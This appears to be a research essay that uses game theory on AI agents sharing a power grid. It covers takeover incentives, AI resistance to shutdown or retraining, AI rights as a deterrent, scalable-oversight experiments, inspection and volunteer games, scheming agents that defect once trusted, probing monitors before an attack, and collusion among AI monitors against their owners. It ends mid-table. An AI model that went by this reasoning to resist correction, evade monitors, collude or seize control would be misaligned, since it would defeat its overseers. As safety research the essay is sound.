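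AI agents can gain power much faster than states can, because an owner can replace a model overnight. Suppose two equally strong agents, A and B, share a grid whose output is worth 1 a day. Both have a discount factor of 0.95, and a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of the output. Tonight A's owner will install a new model that makes A four times as strong as B. Under the simple rule above, this will raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent.

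If B attacks today, it can expect half of the 0.8 that survives, or 0.40 a day, which is worth 8.0 in total. From tomorrow, A could get 0.64 a day by fighting and will accept no less, so B will keep at most 0.36. Even if A gives B all of today's output, peace is worth only 7.84 to B, so B attacks. Both would be better off if A kept a promise to let B have 0.45 a day permanently, but A would have no reason to keep it after the upgrade.

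Postponing the upgrade would not help, because B would face the same choice the day before it. Dividing the upgrade into steps could. If A's chance of winning rose to 65 percent tomorrow and 80 percent the day after, A could give B the full output on both days before the upgrade was complete. Peace would then be worth 8.45 to B, more than an attack. After the first step, an attack would be worth only 5.6 to B, so B would still prefer peace. More patient agents need a slower schedule. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same upgrade would need seven daily steps. Owners could also avoid the problem by upgrading all their agents together.

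The rising side has the opposite incentive. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state keeps the peace so that it can keep getting stronger. The prediction is not always right, and they cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway. But if it holds for AI agents, an agent's good behavior before an upgrade is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

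Concessions can also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, which were valuable partly because they gave their holder a military advantage. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, states can settle such disputes peacefully if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell shows that a sudden jump in the chance of winning can cause a war only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of them, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Agents on the grid could probably bargain over minor substations, but they would find it much harder to bargain over the line that powers their own computers.

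Powell describes another motive for attack that doesn't require a shift in power. A state that deters a rival has to keep paying for defenses indefinitely, and it may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. Four agents that had to audit a powerful neighbor every few minutes could likewise decide that removing it would be less work than continuing the audits.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that states' inability to make binding promises, in particular, creates a significant risk that one will attack before a rival builds it.

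### Giving a stronger party a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this kind of reasoning to humans and AIs with roughly human-level abilities and different goals. Each side can either "ignore" the other or "attack", which means trying to disempower it permanently. In the notation used here, the payoffs are T = 5,000 for a lone attacker, C = 3,000 each for peace, R = 1,000 each for mutual attack, and S = 0 for the victim of a lone attack. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

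The law helps create these incentives by letting a company shut down or retrain an AI it owns if the AI's goals differ from the company's. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and people who foresee the resistance have more reason to shut it down. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because the other might recover and strike back, so each aims for a victory the other can't undo. Legal penalties add little deterrence, since the AI already expects to be shut down or retrained.

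A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, and an AI could expect humans to withdraw the right if they began to fear the AI's growing power. Humans and AIs can't solve the problem with a contract not to attack each other either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the contract.

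Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and both sides gain from each one. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a lone attack, so continued trade is worth more than attacking.

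The model ignores discounting, and Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. This holds only if the parties are very patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor between trades, δ, is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, all future trade is worth 300, and no number of trades would be enough. More frequent trade would help, because it would bring δ closer to 1. At a daily discount factor of 0.95, the parties would need about 84 trades a day.

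The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if attacking erased everything it had earned from trade. An AI that could keep those earnings would compare the 5,000 only with what it could earn from future trades. It would have no reason to become more peaceful as its wealth grew, and might use that wealth to prepare an attack.

Peace is not certain even if trade is valuable enough. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so each should still attack if it is sure the other will. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AIs become dangerous, which would show that humans intend to cooperate.

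Rewards can work even when the power gap is so large that the weaker side can't win a fight, but only if the stronger side would lose something by attacking. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war between humans and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 percent from war, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and war destroyed only 2 percent, it would expect 93.1 percent and humans 4.9 percent. Any peaceful division would then have to leave humans with less than 7 percent.

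The weaker side also needs something to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might trade with humans even if it were better at every task, because time and computing power spent on minor jobs would not be available for more valuable ones. Economists call this comparative advantage. The incentive to trade could last a long time if the AI were short of computing power, which human workers don't use up, but it could fail if the AI were short of something humans need to survive, such as energy. They accept that an AI with almost no such limits would have no reason to cooperate.

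Trade would probably do less to prevent conflict between AI agents than between AIs and humans. The five agents on the grid all run on chips and electricity, so a strong agent that seized its neighbors' computers could run copies of itself on them. Those copies could do the neighbors' work better, so the strong agent would lose little by ending trade.

Salib and Goldstein also worry that an AI could use its new rights to become too powerful to restrain. They suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and making them disclose how they use computing power. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. This would make a takeover less valuable, even if no victim survived to retaliate. On the grid, if automatic damage cut the value of a takeover from 3.2 to 2.8, an agent would cooperate unless its chance of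 success exceeded 83 percent, up from 68 percent. That would deter even the agent ten times as strong as each peer, provided that it couldn't disable the system first. But if the system went off by mistake, it would damage the grid when no agent had attacked.

### Watching an agent that knows more

Strong agents may also be better at hiding what they do. Researchers study a version of this problem as "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

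They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini had a 400-point advantage in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy within a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

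A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is hardly better than chance. The other three rates are far below the 31.8 percent needed to deter a takeover with Gan's payoffs. They are also optimistic in one respect, because Engels and colleagues let overseers work in stages and chose the number of stages that worked best. A trusted model may check one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next.

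The figures are projected from trends in matches between models, and the games are much simpler than a real takeover. The researchers told the models to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided what happened. Greater intelligence also didn't always help attackers more than defenders. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models did better as Guards but hardly any better as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because their altered programs worked more often. When the programs worked, they were no better than less capable ones at hiding the flaw.

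More recent research suggests that overseers sometimes fail because they don't know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap (2026)* tested nine language models as monitors. In the clearest cases, a leak appeared as a value of the wrong type for the requested field. The models averaged 60.9 percent, and the best reached 70 percent. More capable models showed no detectable advantage, though a test of only nine models could have missed all but a large one. A 20-line program could do the task perfectly, and the models scored 99.7 and 100 percent once the researchers told them what to compare.

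In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found another way to help a weak overseer. They used a language model to answer simple factual questions about an agent's actions, and a logic program to check from the answers whether the agent had broken any rule. Suppose an agent books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. A model judging the whole trip might miss the mismatch, but the logic program would catch it. The program also doesn't use the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't change its result.

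With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90 percent accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count roughly measures its size. The researchers scored accuracy by agreement with a panel of three leading AI models, so the test would miss any deception that the whole panel missed.

These methods could let a weak agent on the grid notice that a much stronger neighbor held keys it shouldn't have. They would help less against a plan nobody had anticipated, because somebody has to write the questions and rules first. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* offers formal guarantees for overseeing agents that take many actions in sequence. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that typically use past cases to keep errors below a chosen rate. Limiting the error rate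 is useful for ordinary violations, but missing a single takeover would be enough to lose the grid.

Companies may not yet be using these scalable oversight protocols much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, though developers do apply related methods to contain untrusted agents while they run.

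### Whether weaker agents can restore the balance together

If one agent is too strong for any single peer to deter, its peers can join forces. Under the simple rule for fights, their strengths add up, so a larger group can deter a stronger agent. But each member of a larger group has a smaller share of control to lose. The table uses Gan's other assumptions and the assumption that all the agents, including the strongest, expect equal shares.

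| Agents sharing control | Strongest agent they can deter if all respond | If half respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 times one peer | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 7.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 50 | 18.6 times | 9.3 times |

Going from five agents to fifty raises the limit about sevenfold, while the number of responding peers grows twelvefold. More owners will also usually need longer to agree, so a larger coalition may be stronger but slower to respond. If only half of a group of twenty respond in time, their limit is 3.9 times one peer, slightly below the 4.3 times for ten agents that all respond.

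A coalition also has to act early rather than wait to see whether an attacker will stop, because the attacker may grow stronger with each victim. Suppose one of five equally strong agents takes over the others' computers one at a time. After two victims, it has the strength of three agents against two, and a 60 percent chance of taking the rest. After three, it has an 80 percent chance against the last peer. With Gan's original payoffs, a threat by the remaining peers could still deter it after two victims but not after three.

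Adding peers helps less when they have trouble understanding what they see. If each of four peers had an independent 10 percent chance of recognizing a takeover, as in Backdoor Code, at least one would recognize it 34 percent of the time. That would be just enough for deterrence if the others believed the alarm and always stopped the attack. If all four missed the same signs, they would recognize a takeover no more often than a single peer would.

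The Mafia game is the closest test of a coalition in Engels and colleagues' experiments. Five villagers face one hidden enemy that eliminates a player each night, and by day they discuss their suspicions and vote to remove somebody. The villagers' estimated success rate was only 13.5 percent against an enemy with a 400-point advantage. Every game had five villagers and one enemy, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger coalition would help. The villagers also didn't know who the enemy was, whereas agents on the grid might be able to trace a suspicious command to its source.

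A coalition strong enough to stop an agent may also be tempted to attack it before an upgrade. An agent as strong as each of its four peers has a 20 percent chance of defeating all of them together, but if its owner makes it ten times as strong, that chance rises to 71 percent. If we treat the four peers as one patient party, then under Powell's condition they have reason to attack before the upgrade unless a fight would destroy more than about a third of the grid's value.

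## Whether peers have reason to watch and to act

A coalition strong enough to stop a takeover is useful only if its members watch one another and act on what they find. Reading a neighbor's logs takes computing time that an agent could spend earning money for its owner, and cutting a neighbor off may cost much more. Each of the four peers therefore has reason to leave both tasks to the others.

### Why some violations always remain

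In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses the complaint to introduce a standard model of inspectors and the people they inspect. If nobody checked tickets, passengers who cared only about money would never buy a ticket. If inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would pay, the inspectors would collect no fines, and the company could save money by dismissing them. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random.

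Suppose the fare is 2, the fine is 40 and a check costs 4. The inspectors check one passenger in twenty, so the expected fine equals the fare. One passenger in ten rides without a ticket, so the fines just cover the cost of checking. Avenhaus suggests that Munich's inspectors fell short of this partly because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognize them.

The same reasoning applies to any monitor that uses its own resources to check. Let k be what the monitor loses by making a check and b what it gains from catching a violation. If violations occur with probability v, a check earns vb − k on average. The monitor always checks if v is above k/b, which drives violations down, and never checks if v is below k/b, which brings them back. The violation rate therefore settles at k/b rather than zero, because a monitor that never finds violations stops checking. A heavier penalty doesn't change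 this rate unless the monitor receives part of it, and otherwise only lets the monitor check less often.

On the grid, a peer that stops a takeover gets 1.0, the payoff of open conflict, instead of 0.6, so its benefit b is 0.4. If an audit lowers its payoff by k = 0.04, then k/b is 0.1 and a neighbor attempts a takeover one time in ten. The peer audits just often enough to make an attempt no better than cooperation, so it catches 32 percent of attempts. The agents then have a 6.8 percent chance of losing the grid each time they play. If they played a new game every day, they would lose the grid within ten days about half the time.

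A peer that expected years of income from the grid would gain far more than 0.4 by saving it, so attempts would be correspondingly rarer. But saving the grid would have to be worth a million times the cost of an audit for the attempt rate to fall to one in a million.

Even if audits use no resources, the problem remains when false alarms harm the auditor. In another of Avenhaus's models, the inspector can check without using resources but sometimes accuses an innocent party, so it would again prefer not to check if it were sure nobody was cheating. Suppose audits catch 90 percent of attempts and raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and a peer loses as much from a false alarm as it gains by catching an attempt. By Avenhaus's formula, neighbors then attempt a takeover about 1.1 percent of the time.

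*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a solution called leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. If a peer commits to catching slightly more than 32 percent of attempts, its neighbor's best choice is never to try. The peer then keeps spending resources on audits that find nothing, which it would not choose to do without the commitment. AI agents may be able to make such commitments more easily than governments, because an owner can put the audit rate in software that the agent can't change. The owner must still keep the audits running after a year in which they find nothing.

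An agent may also probe its monitors before it attempts anything serious. Marinovic and Szydlowski argue that each manipulation that goes unpunished makes people less afraid of their monitors, so they may manipulate partly to find out how good the monitors are. On the grid, an agent planning a takeover could first overdraw a little power and see who noticed. Peers that ignored small violations to save effort would give it useful information. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2022), each audit also teaches the audited party how the auditor works, so fewer audits may deter fraud better in the short term. Peers guarding against a takeover can't easily audit less, since each audit they skip gives the takeover a chance to succeed.

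### When each peer leaves it to the others

Suppose a meter shows something odd on one agent's line and any of its peers could investigate. If at least one does, they all gain b, but each one that investigates loses k. Diekmann (1985) studied games like this in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, where each player would rather somebody else did the work but all are worse off if nobody does it.

A lone peer would always investigate, as long as b is larger than k. With n peers, let z be the chance that any one of them does nothing. A peer that investigates gets b − k for certain. A peer that does nothing gets b unless the other n − 1 also do nothing, so it can expect b(1 − z^(n−1)). In the equilibrium in which all the peers behave alike, these are equal and z^(n−1) = k/b. The chance that nobody investigates is therefore

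z^n = (k/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table gives the results when k/b is 0.1.

| Number of peers | Chance that a given peer investigates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 5% | 9.5% |

Each added peer makes the others less likely to investigate, and this more than cancels its own contribution.

These figures assume that the peers already have something to investigate. If they must decide whether to audit a neighbor that might be attacking, the neighbor can adjust its behavior to theirs. With Gan's payoffs and the same costs, a single monitor faces an attempted attack 10 percent of the time. Four monitors that audit independently face one 13 percent of the time, because another peer may duplicate an audit, which makes it worthwhile only at a higher risk of attack.

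People often do better than this model predicts. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group of two to eight volunteers. Anyone who got the bonus could give up a small sum so that the person left out would get nearly as much. Between 15 and 36 percent offered to pay at the first possible moment, which Bergstrom and colleagues interpret as wanting to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and nobody would know who had paid.

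If 36 percent of peers had this preference, a group of four would include at least one such peer 83 percent of the time and a group of ten 99 percent of the time, so larger groups would be safer. Companies could try to train AI agents to have it. But agents built on the same model would probably all have it or all lack it, and then a larger group would be no more likely to contain a willing member.

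A simpler remedy is to make one agent responsible for each alarm. If everybody knows which agent that is, it does best to investigate, because otherwise nobody will, and the others have no reason to interfere. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can communicate freely, and AI agents can agree on a rota in milliseconds. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) likewise concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can stop cooperating AI agents from leaving a problem to each other. Sharing a decision has the opposite effect. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide one after another and each makes a meaningful contribution, more than one of them will be responsible in some cases.

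Assigning the audit to one agent solves the volunteer's dilemma but not the inspection game. If that agent is free to skip audits, the violation rate will still settle at k/b, so the other agents must be able to see whether it has done each audit and penalize it if it hasn't. The assigned agent might also be faulty, or be the one planning the takeover. If two auditors each fail 5 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will fail only 0.25 percent of the time. Each must be held responsible for its own audit, because otherwise the two will start relying on each other.

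### After detection

A peer that finds a neighbor copying keys still has to act. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators paid too little attention to this step. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection won't deter violators unless they also fear consequences that outweigh their gains. He developed the argument a year later in "After Detection—What?".

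Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes Iklé's reasons why a proven violation may go unanswered. The injured country may not want to put its other long-term policies at risk. World opinion is a weak sanction because people soon forget. The violator can also discourage a response, find a way around it, or put up with it.

Roberts adds two reasons from later decades. Other governments often doubted American evidence of violations, and some may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Countries also showed little interest in violations that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little about North Korea, and East Asian countries did little about Iraq.

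Enforcement can therefore take years. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) examines four attempts to deal with violations, each covering 10 to 17 years. The shortest case concerns a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Agents on the grid have more reason to act than most of these governments had, since a complete takeover would hurt them all. But if the thief first took only one neighbor's keys, the other three might treat the theft as a private dispute, or wait for better evidence, until the seven-hour window had closed.

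Iklé also distinguished measures that only restore the earlier situation from measures that also punish the violator. He thought restoration alone would deter poorly because the violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Under Gan's payoffs, if the four peers cancel the stolen keys and then carry on as before, a thief gets 3.2 when it succeeds and 2.5 when it fails. Honest cooperation also brings 2.5, so an attempt is worthwhile unless the peers are certain to stop it. The threshold of 32 percent applies only if a failed attempt leads to open conflict, in which the thief gets 1.0.

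Open conflict also leaves the peers with 1.0, so after stopping the thief they would rather forgive it. A thief that expects forgiveness has nothing to fear from being caught. This is why Iklé wrote that those who want to deter violations must show they are ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning higher defense spending and the risk of an arms race.

Each peer would also prefer that another lead the response. Suppose one leader is enough, and the leader loses 0.2, perhaps in income. If open conflict follows, each peer gains 0.4 from stopping the takeover, so the leader's loss is half its gain. Diekmann's formula then gives a 40 percent chance that none of the four peers acts, even if all of them have seen the theft. If the leader loses 0.3, that chance rises to 68 percent. The peers would then stop barely enough attempts to deter defection, even if they detected every one.

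Forgiveness makes the peers much more willing to act, but their response then no longer deters the thief. If they expect to return to normal afterwards, each gains 1.9 by stopping the takeover. When acting lowers a peer's payoff by 0.2, the chance that nobody acts falls to 5 percent. A penalty that falls only on the thief can deter it without making the peers less willing to act. If the thief's owner has put down a deposit worth 1.5, the peers can take it and still go back to cooperating with the thief. A failed attempt then earns the thief 1.0, so the 32 percent threshold applies again.

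The offender may also threaten whoever reports it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor whose target can retaliate. If an intervention closely follows each report, the target can tell when the monitor has reported it and can threaten to retaliate in that case. On the grid, an agent that controlled a neighbor's power line could threaten to cut the neighbor's power after any audit by the owners. If the owners also carried out some audits without a report, the agent couldn't be sure that its neighbor had reported it.

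### Testing the monitors

Peers may also claim to have checked when they haven't. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

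In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of his pay unless he counts the money.

Rarer tests require larger rewards for passing them. In a version with a worker and a monitor, an employer occasionally asks the worker in secret to shirk. Suppose this happens 1 percent of the times the monitor should be watching, and watching costs the monitor 1. The employer pays the monitor 1.01 for correctly reporting work and 100 for correctly reporting shirking. A careful monitor earns 2 on average, or 1 after its costs. A monitor that always reports work without looking also earns 1, so slightly larger rewards for accuracy make watching the better choice.

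Tests address the main weakness of the inspection game, which is that monitors stop looking when there is nothing to find. They give monitors something to find even if nobody breaks the rules. Adding a second layer of monitors to watch the first would be less reliable. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows that if each monitor can accept a bribe from the one it watches, a chain of monitors can't produce honest investigations unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

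A test of the grid's monitors has to use a harmless substitute, because an agent that took the whole grid couldn't undo it the way Ann can put the money back in the till. Rahman notes that the worker in his example needn't shirk and could do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks. He also mentions that American airport authorities test baggage inspectors by superimposing pictures of bombs on their screens.

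On the grid, the owners could test whether agents are willing to act as well as watch by secretly instructing one of them to copy dummy keys that look real but control nothing. The others would have to detect the theft, agree on a response and issue new keys, and the owners could measure whether they finished in time.

A test like this works only if the monitors can't distinguish it from a real attack. If dummy keys differ from real ones in some detail, the monitors can earn their rewards by looking for just that detail. They also must not stop responding because a neighbor says it is taking part in a test, since a real thief would say the same. Their response has to be easy to undo, because an agent that fears an attack might otherwise answer a test with a real first strike. Repeated tests would also show a future attacker how its peers detect and stop a theft.

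Someone outside the group has to run the tests. Rahman shows that the scheme fails if the monitor or the worker gives the secret instructions, so five agents with equal standing couldn't run it among themselves, though their owners could run it jointly. The scheme would also fail if the agent taking part in a test warned the monitors.

Even a good record in these tests provides limited assurance. To be 95 percent confident that monitors miss fewer than 1 attack in 100, the owners would need 299 drills in a row without a miss. For 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000, and either result would apply only to attacks that resembled the drills.

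### Whether the agents can afford to watch less

This checking and testing costs money. Gan's states would not pay for enough monitoring to stop 99 percent of attempts, and the agents' owners may also try to spend less on it.

One option is to make the group smaller. In Ray (2025), *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, a system designer sees only a noisy measure of a team's total output, and the noise grows faster than the team. A supervisory agent can reduce the noise, but the designer can't see how much effort it makes and so pays it partly according to the measured output. The supervisor measures carefully because it dislikes swings in its income. Ray suggests that an AI agent might be risk-averse in this way because a very low payoff could exhaust its computing budget.

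The best team size in Ray's model falls as supervision becomes more costly or measurement noisier. If the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size, Ray's formula implies that doubling the cost of supervision halves the best size. But smaller groups can deter only weaker attackers. The model also concerns ordinary performance, in which agents choose how hard to work. A supervisor that measured only their output might see nothing unusual until a takeover was complete.

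The agents could instead check a neighbor less often once it has behaved well. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring. They compare strategies in simulated populations whose members copy whichever strategies earn more. A trusting agent checks its partner every round until it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, then checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round and copying its partner's last move.

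In a game of average length, 50 rounds, the trusting agent checks an honest partner about 15 times instead of 50. Its strategy was the most successful in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each check reduced the agent's payoff by a moderate amount. Adding trust-based strategies increased cooperation for every reduction that Perret and colleagues tried. Trust also helped when agents sometimes defected by accident. An agent that checks every round retaliates for each mistake and can start a long conflict, while a trusting agent misses mistakes in the rounds it doesn't check.

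Too much trust reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was lower when trusting agents checked 4 percent of the time than when they checked 25 percent of the time.

The simulations included a strategy that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. Perret and colleagues compare this to a scheming AI, which behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Against a partner that checks a quarter of the time, the schemer can defect for about four rounds before the partner responds. In a long game this isn't worthwhile, because the schemer gives up many rounds of cooperation. If the defection is a takeover that needs only one round, the schemer succeeds three times out of four and has no later rounds of cooperation to lose.

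Infrequent checks are less risky when a takeover takes longer. Suppose that any check during an attempt would reveal it in time. If peers checked in a quarter of rounds, they would catch 44 percent of two-round attempts, which is enough to deter with Gan's payoffs, and 99 percent of 16-round attempts. If they checked in only 4 percent of rounds, an attempt would have to last 10 rounds for the threat of being caught to deter it, and 113 rounds for peers to have a 99 percent chance of catching it.

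How often agents check a peer should depend on how much time they have to respond, and the peer's good record is a poor reason to check less often. An agent that plans a single takeover can behave perfectly until it begins. Its peers might safely read its power meter once a week, because they can recover any power it takes. If it could seize the grid within minutes, they would have to check its keys every few minutes, however long it had behaved well.

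## Collusion and shared blind spots among the monitors

Drills and clear duties give honest peers a reason to watch, but they don't help if the peers are colluding. Collusion here means that the monitored agents cooperate to break the rule they are meant to enforce. Two agents on the grid might agree to seize the other three agents' keys and share the proceeds, or all five might lock out their owners' engineers. Monitors can also fail together without agreeing to, because similar models tend to miss the same things.

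### Drexler's conditions

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among AI systems far more capable than people. Others had assumed that such systems would inevitably cooperate against their makers, so it would be pointless to have one check another. Drexler replied that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which the designers choose. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which lists six conditions that favor collusion and six that hinder it, adding communication to the five in the 2019 version.

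| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The five agents on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Few |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Different goals, perhaps the same model |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Free |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, few visible actions | Repeated and visible |
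| Everyone knows all this | Actors lack shared knowledge of their situation | Everyone knows |

Drexler had question-answering systems in mind. Some would propose answers and others, with opposed goals, would criticize them, so one honest critic could expose a false answer. Each would be a fixed model that keeps no memory of the questions it answers, so it couldn't reward an accomplice or punish a traitor. The grid agents run continuously and have to coordinate, so they have most of the features that help collusion. Mutual monitoring itself adds one of these features, visible actions, because peers can't watch each other without them.

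Adding agents makes collusion much harder only if the plan needs all of them. Suppose each agent has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing to take part. If one refusal ruins the plan, it goes ahead 59 percent of the time with five agents and only 12 percent of the time with twenty. If the plan needs only fifteen of the twenty, it goes ahead 99 percent of the time. When Drexler posted his argument online in 2022, one reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. A takeover of the grid might likewise need only some of the agents.

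### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, answered Drexler in the same discussion. If twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, he thought it arrogant to suppose that people could make them defect. The systems might find a strategy nobody had anticipated.

Yudkowsky also sketched a strategy the AIs could use to cooperate with each other. Each AI would model the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. The AIs wouldn't need similar goals, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites. People couldn't join because they can't predict the AIs well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the AIs will do. If people could predict them that well, he added, they could bargain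 with a single AI and wouldn't need several to watch each other.

He also objected to any system of AIs that spy on each other because such AIs have to reason about other minds and about deception, which he considered among the most dangerous things for an AI to think about. The grid agents could avoid some of this reasoning by tracking who holds which keys and ignoring motives, but they would still need to anticipate deception.

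*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion without assuming extraordinary powers of prediction. Rival colonial powers hated each other and still cooperated to exploit the people whose land they took. According to the essay, they did so because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more often than weaker parties can negotiate with any of them. AI agents that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one would have the same advantage.

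Drexler wanted something like a theorem before people dismissed a promising approach. He denied only that collusion is inevitable, so examples of arrangements in which it would happen don't refute him. He also argued that a system able to infer that others exist would infer that some were specialized critics and judges unlike itself, and would see collusion as risky. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and granted that designers might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about systems that can predict each other closely. Neither offered evidence on how capable a system must be to make such predictions.

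### Whether rivals gain by conspiring

Much of the discussion was about whether rivalry among the AIs would stop them from colluding. One participant argued that AIs with different long-term plans for the same resources are in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so any alliance would last only until one member could overpower the rest. Another participant pointed out that two AIs in a truly zero-sum game would be indifferent between both being shut down and getting rid of the people together, then tossing a coin for everything, while AIs with merely different goals would prefer the coin toss.

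That reply is right about zero-sum games, but it compares conspiracy with being shut down, and agents that keep the rule usually get more than nothing. Under Gan's assumptions, if five agents share control equally, keeping the rule is worth 1.42 to each. If two of them seize the grid and divide it, each gets 0.8 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.6. If the two toss a coin for the whole grid instead, each still gets 1.6 on average, because the winner gets 3.2 and the loser is left with nothing after its share of the costs. Three conspirators would get only 1.07 each, so they would do better to keep the rule.

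Each member of a pair therefore gains only 0.18. If failure leads to open conflict, worth 0.28, a 14 percent chance of failure is enough to deter the pair, compared with 61 percent for an agent that hopes to take everything alone. But a pair is harder to stop, because two of the five agents have stopped watching each other and only three are left to respond.

In a plot by all five agents against their owners, the prize is instead whatever the owners currently keep. If the owners left the agents almost nothing they wanted, even a risky plot could look worthwhile. The participant who saw the AIs as rivals also noted that people are potential allies. AIs whose goals partly matched human ones might form a coalition with people against the others. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that people can't make themselves predictable enough to be worth including. People could try to do so through small,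 enforceable trades of the kind that Salib and Goldstein propose.

### How repetition helps a conspiracy

The visibility and patience that help agents enforce a rule also help them enforce a conspiracy. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers that keep prices high at their customers' expense. If one undercuts the other, the other notices with probability ρ, and both then compete at low prices for good. The pact holds if each seller's discount factor is at least

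(T − C)/((T − C) + ρ(C − R)).

Here T is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from the pact and R the profit from ordinary competition. When ρ is 1, this threshold is the same as the one for keeping the rule on the grid. With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 0.82 if a seller notices one betrayal in ten, 0.48 if it notices half, and 0.318 if it notices all of them. Better observation makes cooperation easier to sustain, whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone else.

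Keppo and colleagues then had language models set prices in a simulated market for up to 1,000 rounds, and ran each arrangement ten times. They told the models to maximize profit. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and an impatient one counted only profit from the current round.

| Agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
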